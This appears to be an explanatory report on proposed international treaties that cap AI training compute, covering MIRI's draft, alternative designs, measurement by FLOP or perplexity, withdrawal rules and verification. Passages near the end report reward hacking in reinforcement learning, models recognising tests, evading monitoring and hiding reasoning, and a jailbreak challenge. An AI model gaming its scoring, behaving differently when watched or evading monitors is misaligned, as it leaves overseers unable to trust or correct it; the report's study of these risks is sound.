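On 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run takes about 26 days. During that time the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it thinks the run is safe to continue. The order can cover a class of runs, so a bad result in Toronto could also stop similar work in Seoul. The agency may also test the finished model. Other governments might see a summary of the results but don't get the model.

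The company can then use up to 10^23 FLOP, about a ninth of what the main stage took, for post-training to improve the model's reasoning. The same limit applies to any further training of models made before the treaty. Scher and colleagues think this would prevent large modifications even to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

The draft sets the post-training ceiling for each run and doesn't specify whether several runs on one model count together. If they are counted separately, ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be legal, although together they would use nine times the ceiling. Inspectors could refuse the later runs, since each is large enough to need approval, but a final treaty should specify how to count them.

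If the Toronto company had planned to train on 20 trillion tokens, the run would have required 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above the ceiling, so the run would have been illegal whatever safety tests the model passed. The only exception is that the technical body can authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China objects.

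### How far today's models exceed the limit

Frontier developers passed 10^24 FLOP years ago. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many large models:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 150 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 460 |

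Some of these figures are rough, and Epoch AI calls the one for Claude Opus 4 speculative. But even if the figures were off by a factor of two or three, every model in the table would be far over the limit.

The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is about tenfold every 17 months. If that growth has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs in December 2026 use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 times MIRI's limit. This is an extrapolation, because the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

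Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. When they wrote the draft, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They therefore chose a level they thought was safe with the methods of 2025, and left a margin for better methods. They describe the numbers as their best guesses.

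### Why the draft registers groups of 16 chips

A company could ignore the limit if it had chips that nobody else knew about. The draft therefore requires governments to register every group of connected AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and to bring them all into monitored facilities. The choice of 16 follows from the speed of the chips. At about 10^15 operations a second each, 16 H100s at full use perform 1.6 × 10^16:

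10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about 2 years

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so training takes longer. At 50 per cent utilisation every time doubles, and at 40 per cent it is two and a half times as long:

| Utilisation of 16 H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
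|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 50% | 14 days | 21 weeks | 4 years |
| 40% | 18 days | 26 weeks | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation but also arrive at about a week and two years, because they have the chips calculate with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed.

Few people would therefore use an unregistered cluster to break the main limit, because they would have to wait years for a model that was already out of date when they started. The lower thresholds are much easier to break. Somebody with 16 unregistered H100s could pass the reporting threshold within three weeks and break the ban on large post-training runs within two to six months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the first of these gaps and say the registration threshold may have to be lowered, perhaps to 8 chips. They hesitate to start at 8 because small clusters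 are hard to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists would fall below the current threshold. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own.

The draft calls for continuous on-site monitoring of large data centres because occasional inspections would be useless. The largest data centre that Epoch AI has identified, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in an hour.

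Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of the location, type and number of their chips. It would then update the register every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would need the technical body's approval and would have to give 14 days' notice. Companies could keep their large data centres where they are. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a monitored building and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

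### Control of new chips and research

Registration would soon be out of date if factories could sell new chips freely. Under the draft, the technical body would track every AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to other countries would normally be refused. Selling chip-making machines, even to another member, would require both the United States and China to agree, because a country could use the machines to build its own chip industry and then leave the treaty.

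These controls are more practical for AI chips than for most goods. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. However, China has a growing chip industry, and Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

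The most unusual part of the draft is its restriction of research. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation each year, so a limit on FLOP alone would gradually lose its force. The restrictions cover four areas:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading a training run across many small sites
- advances in making AI chips
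- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. No one could publish, fund or teach the prohibited research. If a professor discovered how to train a model with half the computation, she might have to report it through a secure channel and never mention it in a lecture. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

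Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are "not excited" about it. They cite a precedent in American law, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private laboratory. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional, so courts might strike down a similar rule for AI.

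### Who would run the treaty

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. The council would appoint the body's director-general to four-year terms. In an emergency, the director-general could change the FLOP limits, the cluster size that requires registration or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days without anyone's approval.

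The vetoes would make the treaty easier for the two governments to accept, but would also weaken it. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's consent, and no rule makes an accused member step aside. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, as well as any formal finding that they had broken the treaty. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, whose work the draft protects, but couldn't count on the council to act on what they found.

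Other members would have much less say. They could propose amendments, attend a review conference every three years and take part in the council's discussions by invitation. But an amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it, so Canada, for example, could be bound by a stricter limit it had never voted for, with no remedy except to leave.

### Sanctions and the use of force

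A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the other would have to give one within five days. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions would include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take them against another member or a country that had never joined, if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Force would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat was over, and could not use the operation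 to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each action.

Scher and colleagues say that states already act this way, citing the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They argue that clear rules deter violations better than unspoken threats and leave less room for abuse. They also hope the treaty's inspections and deadlines would give a worried government something to try before bombing.

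This clause has serious problems. It relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the result might be dangerous. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't joined it, and such a country would not have promised to hold back if someone bombed its data centre. If that country had nuclear weapons, the strike could start the kind of war that the treaty should prevent.

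The draft's definitions make this clause broader than it first appears, because members would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. That would include a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. An attacker would still have to show that force was proportionate, which would be very hard for so weak a model. But it would make that judgement itself and face review only later. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a finding against itself.

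### Leaving MIRI's treaty

A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording that negotiators have reused from one arms treaty to the next. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove its registered chips and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. The United States would have to give up data centres such as the one in New Carlisle. After leaving, a country could still be the target of Protective Actions.

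A government that believed its supreme interests were in danger would probably keep its chips and accept the consequences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

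### Two other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier and shorter draft, also sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. It is stricter in one respect, because it bans possessing and using models above the ceiling as well as developing them. GPT-4 and every current frontier model would have to go offline, including those that armed forces use. Developers of models above 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's reporting threshold, would have to show that they followed safety rules such as outside audits. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. They could leave the treaty with six months' notice and keep their chips.

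The treaty text names no developer that may exceed the ceiling. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), proposes an international laboratory called MAGIC, which would be the only place allowed to train larger models. Its researchers would study how to control powerful AI, and would probably work more carefully without competitors to race against. But the case for a ceiling is that nobody knows how to control the most powerful systems, and the laboratory's researchers would begin without that knowledge too.

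The third design is a "conditional" treaty with no fixed ceiling, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A large training run would lead to an investigation instead of a ban. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine any model above it at agreed points during development, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors would check the company's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the company's government would have to make sure the company paused. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply these rules to both civilian and military models, and they reject an exemption for an international laboratory.

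| | MIRI's draft | Miotti's cap | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight starts at** | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | A level that safety institutes choose |
| **Development must stop** | Above 10^24 FLOP, or when the technical body orders a pause | Above 10^24 FLOP | When safety institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| **Exemptions** | Projects that the technical body considers safe | None in the treaty; MAGIC in the companion paper | None |

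The conditional treaty would restrict companies much less if models turned out to be safe, because companies could keep building larger ones. But it depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also think only a country's own institute may be able to examine its models in depth. The United States would then have to trust China's tests of Chinese models, and China has no state agency that specialises in such tests. MIRI's draft avoids much of this difficulty by using inspectors from both countries and banning large training runs whatever the tests show.

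### How a limit would end

A treaty that limits training also needs a way to raise or remove the limit. Before doing either, Scher and colleagues would wait for a field of safety research with years of proven success, wide agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They expect this to take years, possibly decades. Their treaty has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep the limit indefinitely by refusing to change it.

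In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement to limit training compute, that some weaker countries have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. He then judges possible conditions for raising the limit by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether the condition is met only when the risk has fallen. The others are how much freedom the condition leaves each state, how easily everyone can tell that it has been met, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

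| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | States' freedom | Ease of checking | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

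By these ratings, the most accurate condition for lifting the limit is also one of the least tried. A fixed period is easy to check, but it can run out while the danger remains, and companies can spend the final year preparing to restart training. A panel of experts could judge whether safety had improved, but governments would first have to agree on what to ask. Asking about the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years would address the central concern, but a government that worried more about unemployment, or was more willing to take risks, might reject the answer.

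Answering a narrower question can give false reassurance. Finke describes a system that researchers tested by paying people to try to make it produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Companies that wanted the limit lifted would also work hard to pass whatever test the treaty named.

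Finke therefore recommends a combination. The limit would last five years, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Under MIRI's draft the limit would stay in place during a deadlock, while under Finke's plan a government that wanted to start training again could refuse an extension. That would make his version easier to sign, but it might end before anyone had made AI safer.

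### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice, whereas MIRI requires 12. He imagines a country outside the treaty obtaining enough chips for a frontier training run and starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately could train by the time the outsider was ready. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could have an eight-month head start. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites have a shorter period.

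MIRI's longer notice period would protect the remaining members by giving them time to check that the departing country had shut down its chips, and to respond if it hadn't. MIRI would also deal with an outsider differently, by cutting off its chips and eventually threatening force, so members would have less reason to leave in a hurry. The disagreement depends on whether the remaining members could stop an outsider. If they couldn't, a year's notice would put the countries that kept their word at a disadvantage.

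Finke's four-month figure suits a high limit better than one as low as MIRI's. Four months is the time needed to build a data centre for a frontier model, and Finke notes that construction times could be shorter if the treaty restricted smaller data centres. An outsider might also already have 1,000 H100s, which can reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Under MIRI's limit, even four months might therefore be too long to protect a member from an outsider's head start.

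### What a limit would cost

The largest drawback would be losing the good that stronger models could have done. Under MIRI's limit, Anthropic could have kept using Claude Mythos to find security flaws but could not have trained a better successor, and researchers would have had only today's general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues also list losses for industry and financial markets, the end of America's technological lead, and the risk that inspections would reveal secrets. They consider all this worth accepting to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. A reader who expects safety research to succeed without a long halt could reasonably disagree.

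Scher and colleagues reject the easier plan of waiting for clearer signs of danger. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, and that requires much more intrusive monitoring. The draft treaty's restrictions on training are based on their judgement in August 2025 that existing models couldn't do much to help build superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then, so a treaty signed today might need controls on their use that the draft doesn't contain.

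A limit would also give a few officials a lot of power. Two governments could decide which models the rest of the world may train, and every member would have to track who owns chips and what AI researchers study. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the people who controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, might gain power that nobody could take back. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't justify letting two countries amend the treaty for everyone else. A larger council or a vote for all members on amendments would make power less concentrated, although decisions would take longer.

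The immediate obstacle is that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat this in the version they published in July under the same title. MIRI replies that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a disaster or a near miss. Governments would then have little time to negotiate, which is one reason to have a draft ready, even if its numbers and rules on force would need a lot more work.

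## What a training limit would measure

MIRI and Miotti both set their ceilings in FLOP, although their concern is what a model can do. Governments could instead limit a model's scores on capability tests, or its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about perplexity in late 2026.

| | Training compute | Measured capability | Perplexity |
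|---|---|---|---|
| **What it counts** | Arithmetic operations in training | Test results, often merged into one index | Errors in predicting unseen text |
| **When it is known** | Before training, from the plan | After training, or roughly from partly trained copies | During and after the main stage of training |
| **How to get round it** | Better methods, distillation, hidden runs | Holding back on the tests | Making the model predict the test text badly |
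| **Who could check** | Inspectors at the data centre | Testers with access to the model | Testers with access to the model before post-training |

### Why MIRI counts FLOP

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but testers can't measure a model's capability until the model exists. If they discover that it can guide someone through making a pathogen, a thief can already copy it. By contrast, a company can calculate how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, so inspectors can refuse permission in time. Frontier training also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to find and count than abilities are to measure.

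A capability limit would also need a precise scale. One of the best available is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is 6.9 points wide. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's strongest unreleased model in November 2026 was also 6.9 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. If a treaty set a ceiling of 155, governments would therefore argue over differences as large as a new generation of models.

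### How a fixed limit loses force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. After t months, a limit of C permits a model that would once have needed

C × 2^(t/h) FLOP,

where "once" means with the methods available when the limit began. Take MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, an h of 12 months and a period of five years, the length of the agreement that Finke recommends. The exponent is 60/12 = 5, and 2^5 is 32. A company that kept exactly to the limit could then train a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

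The result depends heavily on h:

| Compute needed halves every | After 1 year, the limit permits | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 12 months | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 24 months | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |

To hold capability steady, governments would have to halve the limit every h months, but this would work only for a while. A model that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start would need only 10^22 after six and a half years if h is 12 months, or after a little over three years if h is six months. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI would leave unregistered, can perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. This is why the draft also restricts research into better methods.

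Nobody knows h precisely. To measure it, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, which makes h about 13 months.

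Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's ceiling, and many improvements help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique saves about 10 per cent of the compute in a small run but three quarters in a large one. The true h at 10^24 FLOP could therefore be shorter than 13 months. Patel and Han also tested only public methods, while the leading companies keep their best ones secret.

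A disclosure by Anthropic suggests a much shorter h at the frontier. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025. If Anthropic beat Grok 4 with less than a fifth of the compute within 16 months, h would be under seven months. This is a crude comparison between two companies, and xAI may have been less efficient. Still, it suggests that a frontier model now needs less than the 5 × 10^27 FLOP extrapolated from past growth.

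backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. MIRI's limit is also a hundred times lower, so a model just under 10^26 would still be illegal. The news is much worse for anyone who wants a high ceiling that spares today's industry. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

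### What a FLOP count can miss

Distillation lets a developer move much of the work outside the training run. Suppose an existing model with 500 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a company trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them:

Writing the solutions: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

If inspectors counted only the second figure, they would miss about 94 per cent of the computation. They would also miss the computation used to train the larger model. A treaty could count the writing of the solutions as part of the training run, but inspectors would then need to know where the data came from. If the company had bought the solutions through a foreign reseller, inspectors could not learn this from the chips in its own data centre.

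In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour whatever scored well. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, so a limit also has to specify whether they count. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time leading developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. MIRI's separate ceiling for post-training would restrict reinforcement learning if the attempts count.

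Long reasoning takes place after training, when people use the model. A 10-billion-parameter model needs about 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as many and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute stays the same. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assume that progress comes from making the main stage of training larger, while companies were already turning to reasoning.

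How much this matters varies by task. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent models depend on having more attempts and tools, or because developers had not trained them for such tight conditions. A government that wanted to limit this source of capability would have to regulate how people run models, which a training limit does not do.

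### OpenAI's case for perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Perplexity reflects improvements in data and methods.

During the main stage of training, known as pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, testers give the model text it has not trained on and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually followed:

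log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of those probabilities)

Researchers also call this number the loss, and a lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November.

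Two days after Pachocki's post, the evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the range it calls transformative in two and a half to four months, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate.

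The acceleration may not last. Another LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the jump could be two years of ordinary research taking effect at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the jump is a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts that, but notes that OpenAI's test text is small and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the scores.

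Capability indexes did not accelerate nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If this hypothesis is right, the same fall in loss leads to different gains in ability for different models.

### Agreed limits that rise over time

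On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what people want, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

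This is a proposal for companies, but governments could write similar steps into a treaty. Compared with MIRI's draft, it would let development continue while safeguards kept up. The steps would be hard to choose. Nobody can measure "how smart relative to people" a model is, and perplexity is a poor substitute because nobody knows in advance which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI can say what happened at 0.76 only because a model has already reached that level. If governments set the next limit at 0.70, they would be guessing about the dangers on either side of it.

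### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published the losses of Anthropic's own models. He considers loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, gives the figures:

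| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

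His second objection is that a company under a limit would want its model to seem weak and could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it ends pretraining or train the model partly towards another objective, and the model could still perform just as well after reinforcement learning. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors are more likely to catch.

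Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training tasks, and if a task's scoring is flawed, the model can learn to raise its score instead of doing what its developers intended. Four recent Claude models went through post-training together, and those that were stronger after pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

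This last piece of evidence is weak. It comes from four models by one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

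The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is much harder to rebut, because the losses come from OpenAI itself. It means that a treaty cannot use loss as its only measure, but loss could still be one of several. A treaty could combine a limit on loss with MIRI's ceiling on post-training compute, which would also make it harder for companies to switch to heavier reinforcement learning.

Governments would still need a common test. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Inspectors could test American and Chinese models on the same text and divide each model's total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so that the way a model splits words would matter less. They would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that knew it could train a model to predict it badly.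 They would also have to choose the mix of languages carefully, because testing on English text would make a model trained mainly on Chinese look weaker than it was.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the results on unreleased models. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Because the wait applies to a model that already exists, it doesn't require predicting the model's abilities, but it comes too late to stop a company from building a dangerous one.

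### Compute thresholds in existing law

Several laws already set thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP, but none of them caps training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may train a model with a hundred times more compute if it meets the same duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers have safety duties.

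GPT-4, which MIRI's treaty would ban outright, is above the European threshold and below the two American ones.

A threshold that triggers duties can be fairly crude. If it is too low, a developer has to do an unnecessary risk assessment of a harmless model, whereas a cap at the same level would stop anyone from building it. Legislators can also add other criteria, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities justify them.

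If the threshold is too high, dangerous models escape the rules, and this becomes more likely every year as models need less compute to train. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, although it expects this to bring more of its own models under the rules.

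## How compliance could be checked

Two governments can exchange testing methods without monitoring each other, but neither would keep to a limit on training for long if it couldn't tell whether the other was doing the same. The techniques for checking a training limit range from satellite images, which anyone can buy, to devices that have been proposed but not built.

### What each kind of agreement needs

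The United States has its own reasons to test whether a model can help someone make a virus, whatever China does. Sheehan therefore thinks the two governments can exchange testing methods without trust, which he considers unrealistic anyway. He wants officials to gain confidence in how well the other side understands a risk, rather than in its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take the danger of escaped AI agents very seriously, the Americans can't verify that, but they can ask how Chinese testers stop a model from noticing that it is in a test. A detailed answer, including what went wrong the first time, is hard to improvise, so it would suggest that the testers have worked on the problem.

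The Americans would still have to judge from China's interests whether it would act on what it knew. Sheehan thinks even this is useful, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it takes none.

Some guardrails would be very hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, predicts severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. To check the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in military decisions, inspectors would need to study the software and procedures of a rival's armed forces.

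Verifying a training limit requires proof that no prohibited training has taken place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, divides this task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared training runs took place as described, that the resulting models meet the rules, that known data centres were used for nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Inspectors must do all four well, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check.

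| Method | Evidence it yields | Secret it could expose | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Who owns how much computing power | Total capacity and its location | Feasible for new chips | Chips that are already in use |
| Searching for hidden sites | Addresses of large data centres | Intelligence sources | In use today | Small sites look ordinary |
| Monitoring declared chips | Whether chips are training a model | Model designs, code and user data | Experiments on single chips | No test in a full data centre |
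| Short-notice inspections | A direct look inside a building | Anything else in the building | Legal precedent only | Inspectors need an address |
| Whistleblowers | Tips about any violation | Trade secrets | Ready | A small, loyal team may stay silent |

### Counting chips

New AI chips come from very few places. The supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and three companies that make the fast memory these chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposal, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produce all the processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored data centre. If they lost track, governments could halt production.

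The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of roughly 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those are about as fast as H100s, one in a thousand of them would be enough to break MIRI's limit within a month. Inspectors could also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, has located about 15 per cent of the world's stock.

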